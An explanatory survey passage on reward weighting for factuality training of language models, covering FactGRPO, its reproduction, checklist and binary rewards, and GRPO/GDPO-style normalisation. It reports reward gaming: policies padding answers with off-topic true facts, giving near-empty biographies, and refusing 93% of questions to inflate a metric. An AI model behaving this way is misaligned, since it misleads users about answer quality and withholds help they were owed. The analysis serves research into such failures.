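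A claim checker called VeriScore does the counting. It uses a language model to extract and judge the claims, and Google searches to find the evidence. The original software takes about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for reinforcement learning. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel, using 32 GPUs for the checking alone. VeriScore checks each claim, but the policy gets only one reward for the whole answer.

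### How the weights decide between a short and a long answer

Suppose one answer makes 4 claims, all supported, and another makes 25, of which 20 are supported, and the judge gives both the same verdict. If λ is 0, the short answer scores higher, with 4/5 = 0.800 against 20/26 = 0.769 for the long one. With natural logarithms, the detail term adds 1.61λ to the short answer and 3.04λ to the long one. The long answer therefore scores higher once λ is above about 0.021, which lies between the two nonzero values that the researchers tried, 0.01 and 0.1.

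The stated purpose of the 1 in the denominator is to avoid division by zero, but it has a large effect here. Amatya and colleagues point out that it favours answers with more claims at the same precision. A single correct claim scores 0.5, while 50 correct claims score 0.98. With ordinary precision, the two answers in the example would score 1.0 and 0.8, and the long one would score higher overall only if λ exceeded about 0.14.

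When λ is 0 in this formula, adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's probability of being supported is higher than the answer's current score, *F*/(*T* + 1). Almost any safe statement therefore raises a poor answer's expected score. For example, an answer with 5 supported claims out of 15 scores 0.31, and adding ten well-known facts about a related subject would raise that to 0.58 without correcting any errors.

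In early experiments, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then giving many correct facts about immigration law. The relevance term is meant to prevent such answers. With its weight μ set to 0.1, an answer with 25 claims, five of them unsupported, gains about as much reward from beating the reference answer as from removing three of the unsupported claims.

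### Training with and without each term

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on about 3,000 artificial questions, using the most precise of ten sampled answers to each. They then trained it with GRPO on about 4,000 more. The table gives averages over the six test sets. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the policy's answer to the untrained model's.

| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
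|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Without the relevance term, the policy made more correct claims but wrote answers that GPT-4o rated lower. Rewarding detail as well raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. The researchers found that general statements with little relevance to the question had inflated precision and the claim count in these answers. Adding the relevance term at λ = 0.01 brought the win rate back above 50%, but lowered precision by 7.4 points and the number of supported claims by 5.5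 per answer. The 2023 tests showed the same trade-off between relevance and both factuality and completeness.

Raising λ from 0 to 0.1 made answers much more detailed, but it also increased the average number of unsupported claims per answer from 10.8 to 17.0. Precision stayed almost the same because the number of supported claims grew almost as fast.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* warns that a reward for precision alone leads to short answers with little detail. In this table, though, the policy trained on precision alone made more supported claims than the untrained model. The 1 in the denominator may have prevented the loss of detail. The supervised stage did shorten answers, because its examples were chosen by ordinary precision. Afterwards, answers averaged only 17.5 supported claims, and precision was 55.9%.

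The researchers also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They chose pairs that differed in precision but had similar lengths. DPO reached 67.8% precision, about as high as GRPO, but its win rate was only 37.8%.

Their main model has λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, so the main result comes from a reward with no separate term for detail. When asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the untrained model invented a founder and a figure for yearly emergency visits. The trained model left both out and added the hospital's address, which it gave twice.

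All these results depend on automated judges. The researchers did not use human checks because of the cost, which they estimated at about $4 per answer. They used different models for training and testing, but they used VeriScore to define success in both, so a weakness in its method would affect both.

### The reproduction of October 2026

Amatya and colleagues reproduced this method, FactGRPO, along with four other methods of training for factual accuracy. They used the published learning rate and supervised data but had far less computing power. They trained for 400 steps instead of about 3,700, and updated a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, instead of the whole model. Their first run also left out the relevance term. The table compares that run with the published results on biographies and on Alpaca-Fact, a set of factual requests from users.

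| | Biographies: precision | Biographies: supported claims | Alpaca-Fact: precision | Alpaca-Fact: supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, before training | 25.9% | 10.3 | 60.2% | 30.7 |
| Published, after training | 47.1% | 14.8 | 79.7% | 36.9 |
| Reproduction, before training | 35.8% | 12.1 | 61.9% | 20.0 |
| Reproduction, after training | 36.9% | 10.9 | 64.7% | 18.1 |

Precision rose by 1.1 and 2.8 points, compared with published gains of 21.2 and 19.5, and the number of supported claims fell instead of rising. Amatya and colleagues trained with only a tenth of the budget, so they do not treat this result as a test of the method with the full budget. Before evaluating the model, they had predicted a gain far below the published one.

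They then repeated the training with the relevance term and compared all five methods on the same tests. FactGRPO's precision was 34.2% on biographies, against 35.1% for the untrained model, and 62.4% on Alpaca-Fact, against 61.8%. Neither difference was statistically significant. When they discarded irrelevant claims, FactGRPO had a significantly higher F1 score on biographies, which combines precision with the number of supported claims. The gain was only 1.7 points, and it was no longer significant when they raised the number of claims needed for full marks from 20 to 23.

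Even with irrelevant claims discarded, the run without the relevance term did about as well as the run with it. Precision on biographies was 31.6% without the term and 30.1% with it, and on Alpaca-Fact it was 47.1% without and 47.2% with.

FactGRPO also did much worse than the untrained model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with an accuracy of 23.1% against 41.6%. Nearly all of this drop came before training with the reward, since accuracy was already 23.6% after the supervised stage. On SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions, the supervised stage also halved how often the model declined to answer, and the answers it attempted became less accurate.

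#### Off-topic answers

The first run produced several answers like the one about Leon Wildes. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term. Asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple, and that answer scored 0.84. Even with the relevance term in place, losing to the reference would have reduced the reward for these answers by only 0.1.

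The reward gives credit for irrelevant facts, but these runs do not show that the policy learned to add more of them. In the run with the full reward, discarding irrelevant claims removed about 1.1 supported claims per biography from FactGRPO's answers and 1.4 from the untrained model's. On Alpaca-Fact, it removed 4.4 per answer from FactGRPO and 4.0 from the untrained model. At least one irrelevant but supported claim appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, which is at the low end of the range for the methods that gave long answers. A policy trained for ten times as long might add more irrelevant facts.

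#### Short answers and refusals

Two of the other methods show how a model can look accurate by saying very little. One of them, FAITH, gives the model an estimate of what it knows and trains it on short questions. The trained model's biographies averaged about three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. They had the highest precision of all, 37.4%, but contained only 0.4 supported claims on average. The short answers used in the supervised stage seem to be the main cause of the short biographies, which were already three words long before reinforcement learning began.

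KnowRL rewards a correct answer with +2, a refusal with +1 and a wrong answer with −1. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward for answering is 3*p* − 1, so refusing has the higher expected reward when *p* is below two-thirds. In the published results, KnowRL raised the SimpleQA score, which ignores refusals, from 1.92% to 4.56%. Amatya and colleagues tested the released model on 500 of the questions and measured a similar rise, from 2.00% to 5.71%, but refusals rose from 10.2% to 93.0% and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

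#### How far the reproduction can be trusted

The automatic checks were unreliable, especially when they rejected claims. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so it probably understates precision. The language model that looked for irrelevant claims was correct on only 55% of those it discarded. When Wikipedia replaced web search as the source of evidence, precision on biographies fell by about 20 points for the methods that gave long answers, and FactGRPO did significantly better than the untrained model.

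Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once in the common test, so they cannot say how much the results would vary between runs. The reproduction shows that a small budget does not produce the published gains, but it is still unknown whether another group would get them with the full budget.

### Rewarding facts that the model already knows

A count of supported claims gives the same credit to a central fact and to filler. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a checklist of facts for each question. To build it, the researchers sampled eight answers from the model before training, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and kept the supported ones, leaving out duplicates and unimportant items. The first reward is the share of the checklist that a new answer states correctly. The second considers only the checklist facts the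 answer addresses, and is the share of those it gets right. The third is the average probability that the answer's claims are true, as estimated by a small reward model.

These three weights add up to 1. Li and colleagues use three auxiliary rewards: a preference model's score with a weight of 0.1, a penalty for excessive length and a reward for the correct format. Training needs no web searches, because the checking takes place beforehand. The table shows how the main weights affected Qwen2.5-14B. Precision and recall are for LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. Recall depends on the number of supported claims, up to 32. The win rate is for another set, LongFact.

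| Checklist recall weight | Checklist precision weight | Truthfulness weight | Recall | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | | 0.661 | 0.435 | |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.695 | 0.490 | 96.4% |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.434 | 0.679 | 49.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% |

Factuality and completeness do conflict here. With all the weight on truthfulness, precision reached 0.724, but recall fell to little more than half its original value. Recall stayed between 0.68 and 0.70 while the checklist recall reward had a weight of at least a quarter, then dropped by about 25 points in the first setting without that reward. This pattern fits a sharper change than the one Li and colleagues describe, in which recall falls steadily as weight moves to truthfulness. The best balance raised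 precision by almost 12 points without reducing recall.

Rewarding the number of claims, a simpler remedy, also recovered much of the lost completeness. When Li and colleagues trained a reasoning model on a precision score alone, its recall fell from 0.503 to 0.472. Adding a reward for the number of claims raised recall to 0.616 but lowered precision from 0.647 to 0.568. The full checklist method did better than this combination on both recall (0.663) and precision (0.597).

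The auxiliary quality reward was not always necessary. For a version of Qwen that already followed instructions, the researchers removed the quality and format rewards, kept the length penalty and relied on the KL penalty to preserve quality. Recall still rose from 0.548 to 0.708, and precision from 0.548 to 0.580.

A checklist of this kind can contain only claims that appeared in at least one of the untrained model's eight answers. It therefore rewards the policy for including more of the information it can already produce, which may be less than the reader needs. Filler can also still raise the truthfulness reward, because safe general claims increase its average.

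### Giving no reward to an answer with any error

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) drops partial credit. Its reward, Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward), is 1 if a language model judge finds no contradiction between the answer and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 if it finds any. A claim that the documents do not mention does not lower the reward, whereas VeriScore would count it as unsupported. The judge reads the whole answer at once, which makes training two to four times as fast as it would be if claims were checked separately.

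Filler cannot make up for an error under this reward, so the answer with 20 supported claims out of 25 scores 0 if the documents contradict even one of the other five. However, very short answers are the safest. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of contradicting the documents, an answer with 4 claims has a 92% chance of containing no contradictions, while one with 25 claims has only a 60% chance. The reward does not favour completeness or relevance, so the KL penalty has to preserve both by keeping the policy close to a model that already gives full and relevant answers.

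Chen, Asai and colleagues report that training Qwen3-8B with Binary RAR cut the share of incorrect claims in long answers by 39.3%, while the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same. Training on a VeriScore reward also made the model more accurate, but its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell by 22.8%, compared with 1.4% for Binary RAR. The researchers stopped training if a version of the model lost more than 10% on any test of general ability, which may also have helped preserve quality.

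On short questions where the model could say "I don't know", the share of wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, mainly because the model more often declined to answer, so completeness fell too. Its accuracy held up when it had to guess, which suggests that it still had the knowledge.

### Leaving out the doubtful parts

Calibration-aware generation uses no reward in its main stage. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) had a model reason and answer, then used VeriScore to label each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 rewrote the answer using only the reliable steps and adding nothing new. They then fine-tuned the model to write the reasoning, the labels and the rewritten answer, so that it learned to judge its own steps before answering.

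The cut-off for "reliable" has a similar role to the weights in a reward. If a correct statement has a benefit of *u*₁ and a false one a harm of *u*₂, Luo and colleagues show that the best policy keeps a step when its probability of being correct is at least *u*₂/(*u*₁ + *u*₂). If the harm is three times the benefit, the policy keeps steps that are at least 75% likely to be correct. In practice, they chose the cut-off by trying several values.

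They also ran their own versions of the two reinforcement learning methods. The scores are F1, which combines precision with the number of supported claims, averaged over five sets of questions.

| Model | Untrained | Precision, detail and relevance reward | Binary RAR | Calibration-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
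| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

The gain of more than six points on Llama gives some independent support to the three-term reward and suggests that the small budget limited the October reproduction. But the same reward did not improve the two smaller Qwen models. Binary RAR performed about the same as the three-term reward throughout, so binary RAR's advantage in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* may lie mostly in preserving general quality, which F1 does not measure.

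Calibration-aware generation scored highest on every model, though GPT-5 both wrote its training answers and checked the answers in the tests. Its effect on completeness is harder to judge. The three Qwen models' answers became 56% to 63% shorter, and the rewriting could only remove or soften claims. Luo and colleagues conclude that the answers remained informative overall, but on their measure an answer gets full marks for helpfulness once it reaches the median number of supported claims among the models compared. An answer well above that median could therefore lose many correct details without its score falling.

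## Why can changing a weight leave behaviour unchanged?

Wu and colleagues shortened their policy's answers by almost a third when they raised one weight from 0.2 to 0.4, but weights often have much less effect. One reason is that GRPO normalises the combined reward after adding up the parts, which can cancel a weight. Another is that a policy may master an easy reward first at almost any weight. Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA studied both problems in *GDPO* (2026), and several later methods change the weights or the normalisation in other ways.

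### How GRPO can cancel a weight

With several rewards, GRPO calculates a weighted total for each of the *G* answers to a question, then subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation as usual:

$$r_j=\sum_{k} w_k\, r_{k,j}, \qquad A_j=\frac{r_j-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here *r<sub>k,j</sub>* is the score of answer *j* on reward *k*, *w<sub>k</sub>* is that reward's weight, and *A<sub>j</sub>* is the answer's advantage.

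Suppose the policy writes two answers, and two yes-or-no rewards with weights of 1 give each answer a total of 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.7071 and 0.7071. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, because the gap and the standard deviation both double. (These figures use the sample standard deviation. The standard deviation used in the earlier GRPO example would give −1 and 1 in both cases.) An answer that meets both criteria therefore gets no more credit than an answer that meets one. Liu and colleagues argue that it should get more.

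The same division can cancel a weight's effect entirely. Suppose four answers to an easy mathematics question are all correct but only two stay within a length limit. Correctness adds the same amount to every total, so only the length reward separates the answers. With a length weight of 1, the totals are 2, 2, 1 and 1. With a weight of 0.25, they are 1.25, 1.25, 1 and 1. Either way, the advantages are 0.87 for the short answers and −0.87 for the long ones. Cutting the length weight by three-quarters therefore changes nothing for questions like this. The weight matters only when answers to the same question differ in more than one reward.

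*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes an extreme case in language models trained to act over many steps. An extra reward for predictions had a low coefficient, but dividing by the standard deviation cancelled the coefficient. The resulting advantages had magnitudes between 5 and 9, and training collapsed.

GRPO's advantages also depend only on the answers' weighted totals, not on the individual scores behind them. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves this. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MOA*, give an example from role-playing, where three answers score (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) on three criteria. With equal weights, all three get the same advantage, though each fails a different criterion. This is reasonable if the developer chose equal weights because the criteria matter equally, since the answers are then equally good. But training on them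 also makes each answer's fault more likely, so the policy gets little guidance on any single criterion.

### Normalising each reward separately

Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) reverses the order. It standardises each reward within the group, multiplies the results by the weights, and only then adds them:

$$A_{k,j}=\frac{r_{k,j}-\operatorname{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}{\operatorname{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}, \qquad S_j=\sum_k w_k\,A_{k,j}$$

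A final step standardises these sums across the whole batch, which contains the answers to many questions:

$$\hat A_j=\frac{S_j-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{batch}}(S)}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{batch}}(S)+\epsilon}$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The batch step keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards, and some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge without it.

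In the example with two answers, totals of 0 and 1 still give −0.7071 and 0.7071 before the batch step. Totals of 0 and 2 now give −1.4142 and 1.4142, because the better answer scores higher on both rewards and the two standardised scores are added. The batch step divides every answer's sum by the same number, so the second question keeps twice the influence of the first. The length weight still has an effect for the same reason. When all four answers are correct, a length weight of 0.25 gives sums of 0.22 and −0.22, a quarter of what a weight of 1 gives. The weight would cancel only if no answers in the batch differed in any other reward.

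Weights in GDPO, however, don't fix how much one reward counts relative to another, as they do in a plain weighted sum. In a plain sum with weights of 1 on correctness and 0.25 on length, one correct answer is always worth four short ones. GDPO applies the weight to a standardised score, so the relative value of each reward depends on the other answers in the group. If 8 of 16 answers meet the length limit, meeting it is worth 1.9 times the weight. If only one does, meeting it is worth 4.0 times the weight. A developer can therefore no longer use the weights to state how bad one false sentence is relative to one irrelevant clause.

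In return, the scale of each reward no longer matters. A reward that ranges from −3 to 3 doesn't automatically have more influence than one that ranges from 0 to 1, and a reward that adds up many segment scores doesn't gain influence merely because its total varies more. Under both methods, doubling every weight changes nothing, so β alone controls the strength of the KL penalty.

GDPO can also give different advantages to answers with equal total rewards. Suppose two criteria have equal weight, and one answer meets only criterion A, two meet only criterion B, and a fourth meets neither. GRPO gives the first three an advantage of 0.5 each. GDPO gives the first a summed advantage of 0.63 and the next two 0.37 each, because meeting criterion A is rarer in this group. GDPO therefore favours the criterion the policy meets less often, even though the developer weighted both equally.

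GDPO doesn't break every tie. Liu and colleagues mention three answers that each total 1, where the first two meet one criterion and the third meets the other. At equal weights, GDPO would give all three an advantage of zero, although Liu and colleagues write that the advantages would be non-zero. Each answer meets exactly one of the two criteria, so its two standardised scores are equal and opposite, and they cancel.

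### Tool calling with two rewards

Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on tool calling, in which a model chooses a software function and fills in its parameters. The format reward was 0 or 1, depending on the structure of the output. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, depending on how well the function names, parameter names and values matched a reference. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps with four answers per question and averaged the results of five runs.

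They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, a version that DeepSeek-V3.2 uses. This version does distinguish totals of 0 and 1, which give advantages of −0.5 and 0.5, from totals of 0 and 2, which give −1 and 1.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
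| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO did better on both measures, though its lead in format was under one point for the larger model. Without the division, the policy never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability. A more specific explanation may be that correctness could vary by 6 points and format by only 1, so differences in format produced small advantages. Ordinary GRPO enlarges those differences whenever the answers to a question are equally correct. The division that cancels a developer's weight can therefore also help the policy learn from a reward that is numerically too small.

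### When one reward is much easier than the other

Better normalisation doesn't help much if one reward is far easier to earn. Liu and colleagues trained three reasoning models on competition mathematics with two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. Each was worth 0 or 1. With both GRPO and GDPO, the length reward reached almost its full value within about 100 steps, and correctness fell during the same period. For DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, correctness then recovered more with GDPO than with GRPO, where it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

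Across three models and five sets of test problems, GDPO had fewer responses over the length limit in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and tied in one. Its advantage is therefore clearer for length than for correctness, which only partly fits the paper's claim of consistent improvement.

To test whether a lower length weight would make the policy put correctness first, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1-7B and reduced the length weight in steps while keeping the correctness weight at 1. The upper half of this table shows the results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The lower half shows the results with a second version of the length reward, which the policy could earn only if its answer was correct.

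| Length reward | Weight | GRPO accuracy | GRPO over limit | GDPO accuracy | GDPO over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | 55.4% | 85.6% | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For any short response | 1.0 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| For any short response | 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| For any short response | 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| For any short response | 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |
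| Only if correct | 1.0 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| Only if correct | 0.75 | 55.5% | 38.3% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| Only if correct | 0.5 | 56.5% | 43.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| Only if correct | 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

With the original reward, cutting the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong responses by at most 1.3 points, and going from 0.75 to 0.5 reduced it slightly. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly raised the share, which was still below 5%, compared with 85.6% before training. With GRPO, accuracy rose by about one point each time the weight was lowered, but AIME has only 30 problems a year, so changes that small could be due to chance.

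A rough calculation shows why all four weights led to similar behaviour. GRPO at a weight of 1.0 raised the share of AIME responses within the length limit by 83.5 percentage points and lowered accuracy by 5.2 points. If a developer adds up the weighted rewards, that trade raises the total at any length weight above about 0.06, and all four weights were well above this. Changing a weight changes which policy is best only when the weight is near the rate at which improving one reward lowers the other, and a developer usually doesn't know that rate before training.

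### Making the easy reward depend on the hard one

The conditioned reward in the lower half of the table had a much larger effect. At a weight of 1.0, it raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, moving it above the untrained model's, and raised the share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose by only 3.1 points, while the share of overlong responses rose to 29.2%.

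An example shows what the condition changes. Suppose a long attempt at a hard problem is correct 40% of the time, and a short attempt 20% of the time. A correct answer earns 1 and the length reward adds its weight. The average rewards are:

| Length weight | Long attempt | Short attempt, original reward | Short attempt, conditioned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
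| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

With the original reward, the policy earns more by giving up early at every weight in the table, because a short wrong answer still earns the full length reward. With the conditioned reward, a wrong answer earns nothing. The short and long attempts then earn the same at a weight of 1.0, and the long one earns more at any lower weight. On an easy problem, where a short attempt is almost as likely to succeed, the short one still earns more. The test results have the same pattern. With GDPO and the conditioned reward, 12.3% of responses exceeded the limit on AIME but only 1.4% on the easier MATH problems.

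The condition also makes the weight easier to interpret, as how much brevity matters in a correct answer. Liu and colleagues report that behaviour followed the weight more predictably once they added the condition. Their figures support this better for GRPO, where the share of overlong responses rose by 5 to 10 percentage points with each reduction in the weight. With GDPO, nearly all of the increase came when the weight fell from 1.0 to 0.75, and the next two reductions added less than one point. The averages over all five test sets show the same jump, from 4.9% to 12.1%, followed by 12.3% and 13.8%.

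A conditioned reward gives no guidance on answers that fail the condition. For example, if a length reward applies only to correct answers, a policy that is rarely correct rarely learns anything about length. The developer also has to decide which reward comes first. This is easy for mathematics but harder for question answering, where a reader may prefer a complete answer with one small error to a short answer with none.

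Liu and colleagues also experimented with programming problems, using three rewards: one for passing tests, one for short responses that passed every test, and one for code that ran without errors. Models trained with GDPO and GRPO passed about the same share of tests, but those trained with GDPO produced fewer overlong responses and fewer programs with errors on each of the four test sets.

### Weights that follow the stage of training

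A policy that has mastered one reward can still get noise from it, and *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) shows how GDPO can magnify that noise. Suppose four answers score almost the same on a mastered reward, with one answer 0.05 below average and another 0.05 above. On a reward the policy is still learning, the first answer is clearly the best and the others tie. GDPO stretches the differences of 0.05 to −1.41 and +1.41, while the first answer's lead on the other reward becomes 1.73. The first answer ends up with a total of 0.32 and the second with 0.84, so the policy learns more from the worse answer. The original weights cannot prevent this, because standardisation removes the information about how small the differences were.

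Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting (SAW) recalculates the weights for every batch. It divides each reward's standard deviation by its mean, a ratio called the coefficient of variation, and weights each reward in proportion to this ratio. For example, a yes-or-no reward that the policy earns 95% of the time has a ratio of 0.23, and one it earns 20% of the time has a ratio of 2.0. Their weights would be about 0.10 and 0.90.

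The formula keeps a developer's own priorities as a separate multiplier. He et al. say this lets developers control priorities while SAW adjusts for how informative each reward is. But the policy responds to the product of the two, so the developer's priorities affect the balance between rewards at every stage without fully determining it. If a developer gives the mastered reward in this example three times the priority of the other, it still gets only about a third of the other's weight.

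On tool calling, adding SAW to GRPO or GDPO raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 points. On summaries of Reddit posts, SAW raised the total score out of 20 from 18.2 to 18.8 with GRPO and from 18.8 to 19.1 with GDPO. A language model judge scored the summaries for quality and conciseness, and the same judge supplied the training rewards. SAW scored about the same as the gradient-based method from *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, but it added less than 3% to the time per training step, while the gradient-based method added 159% to 189%.

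The coefficient of variation has two weaknesses for error-type rewards. First, it depends on where a scale has its zero. The researchers therefore shift any reward that can be negative, but a learned reward with no lower limit, such as the one from Wu and colleagues' completeness model, needs some substitute that they have not tested. Second, it measures only spread. If a reward varies because its reward model makes many mistakes, SAW would raise its weight just as it would for a useful signal.

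### Weights that fall as a reward nears its maximum

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, use the average score itself. Their method, SA-MRPO, standardises each reward as GDPO does but replaces the weight *w<sub>k</sub>* with

$$\tilde w_k=w_k\,(1-s_k)^{\gamma}$$

where *s<sub>k</sub>* is the batch's mean score as a share of the reward's possible range, and γ sets the strength of the adjustment. With γ = 0, the weights stay fixed and the method is the same as GDPO. With γ = 1, a reward at 90% of its range keeps a tenth of its weight, and one at 50% keeps half.

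Raising γ can make the policy learn to avoid an answer it would otherwise learn to favour. Suppose an answer's weighted score is +1.0 on a format reward at 90% of its range and −0.5 on a correctness reward at 50% of its range. GDPO gives the answer a total of +0.5, but the total becomes negative once γ exceeds ln 2 / ln 5, or about 0.43. Wang and colleagues prove that the sign changes exactly once as γ increases.

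They compared the methods on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with rewards for correct answers and short responses. Accuracy is averaged over four mathematics test sets and, for the trained models, two or three training runs.

| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% | 856 |

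SA-MRPO was the only method to beat the untrained model. Its 2.5-point lead over SAW is uncertain because each method had at most three runs, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. Much of its gain over GDPO came with longer responses, and a lower fixed weight on length might have produced some of the same shift. Adaptive weights did not always help. DVAO, which sets weights from the variance of each reward, reached 40.0%, less than GDPO.

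In other tests with one training run per setting, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons but exceeded the length limit more often in 10. On three of four programming test sets, it also produced more programs that failed to run.

The developer's weights remain in the formula here too, but they set priorities only among rewards with equal room to improve. As a reward approaches its maximum, its influence goes to zero, however large its original weight. This suits a preference for short answers, but not a developer who needs nearly every answer to be free of factual errors, because the pressure to remove errors fades when only a few remain. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not protect what the policy has already learned, as a constraint with a learned multiplier would. The method also requires known upper and lower limits, and it assumes that the policy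 can reach the upper one.

### Correlated rewards

Two rewards that usually rise together can strengthen each other. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that positively correlated rewards have a higher covariance with the total. Suppose GDPO combines three standardised rewards with weights of 1, where the first two have a correlation of 0.8 and the third is unrelated to both. The first reward's covariance with the total is 1.8, and the third's is 1.0. Halving the first reward's weight lowers its covariance only to 1.3, because the second reward still gives high scores to most of the same answers.

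Correlation of this kind may be why Xie and colleagues' separately trained policies did not reliably follow the weights on factuality and completeness.

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, take account of correlation when they normalise the total. The variance of a sum equals the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts, so GRPO's standard deviation already depends on how the rewards vary together. But a reward with a wide numerical range dominates it. In one of their examples with three rewards, the variance of the largest makes up 91% of the total. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations ρ, which have no units:

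$$A_j=\frac{\sum_k\left(r_{k,j}-\bar r_k\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_k\sum_l \rho_{kl}}+\varepsilon}$$

In this formula, *r<sub>k,j</sub>* already includes the weight, and *r̄<sub>k</sub>* is the group's mean. A reward that is the same for every answer in the group drops out of the denominator.

Of all these methods, CorrGRPO stays closest to the developer's stated weights. It leaves the weighted total unchanged, so the answers within a group keep the same order and relative advantages as under GRPO. The weight also still affects the advantages when only one reward varies. In the example with four correct answers, the denominator is about 1, so a length weight of 0.25 gives advantages of 0.125 and −0.125, a quarter of those at a weight of 1. But CorrGRPO doesn't restore the distinction that motivated GDPO. With two answers, totals of 0 and 2 give the same advantages as totals of 0 and 1, −0.5 and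 0.5, because the two rewards are perfectly correlated in the group with totals of 0 and 2, and the method treats them as repeated information.

Weights alone do not determine the balance a policy reaches. Hu and colleagues trained agents to complete a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the data they read, and gave the two goals equal weight in both the GRPO and CorrGRPO runs. A 3-billion-parameter model completed 66.9% of tasks under attack with GRPO and 84.4% with CorrGRPO, while the share of attacks that succeeded was 0% with GRPO and 1.5% with CorrGRPO. They also trained models to write code with seven weighted rewards, and CorrGRPO passed more tests than GRPO and GDPO at all four model sizes. On tool calling, CorrGRPO scored between 1.8 and 2.7 points higher than GRPO.

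### Leaving out conflicting answers

Liao and colleagues' method, MOA, trains role-playing models with rewards for dialogue quality, knowledge of the character and the character's style. These rewards can conflict, since a long answer with bullet points may show more knowledge but sound unlike the character. MOA fits a straight line to each reward's recent averages and measures how far the current average lies above it. The reward furthest above its line becomes the *pivot* and gets the largest weight.

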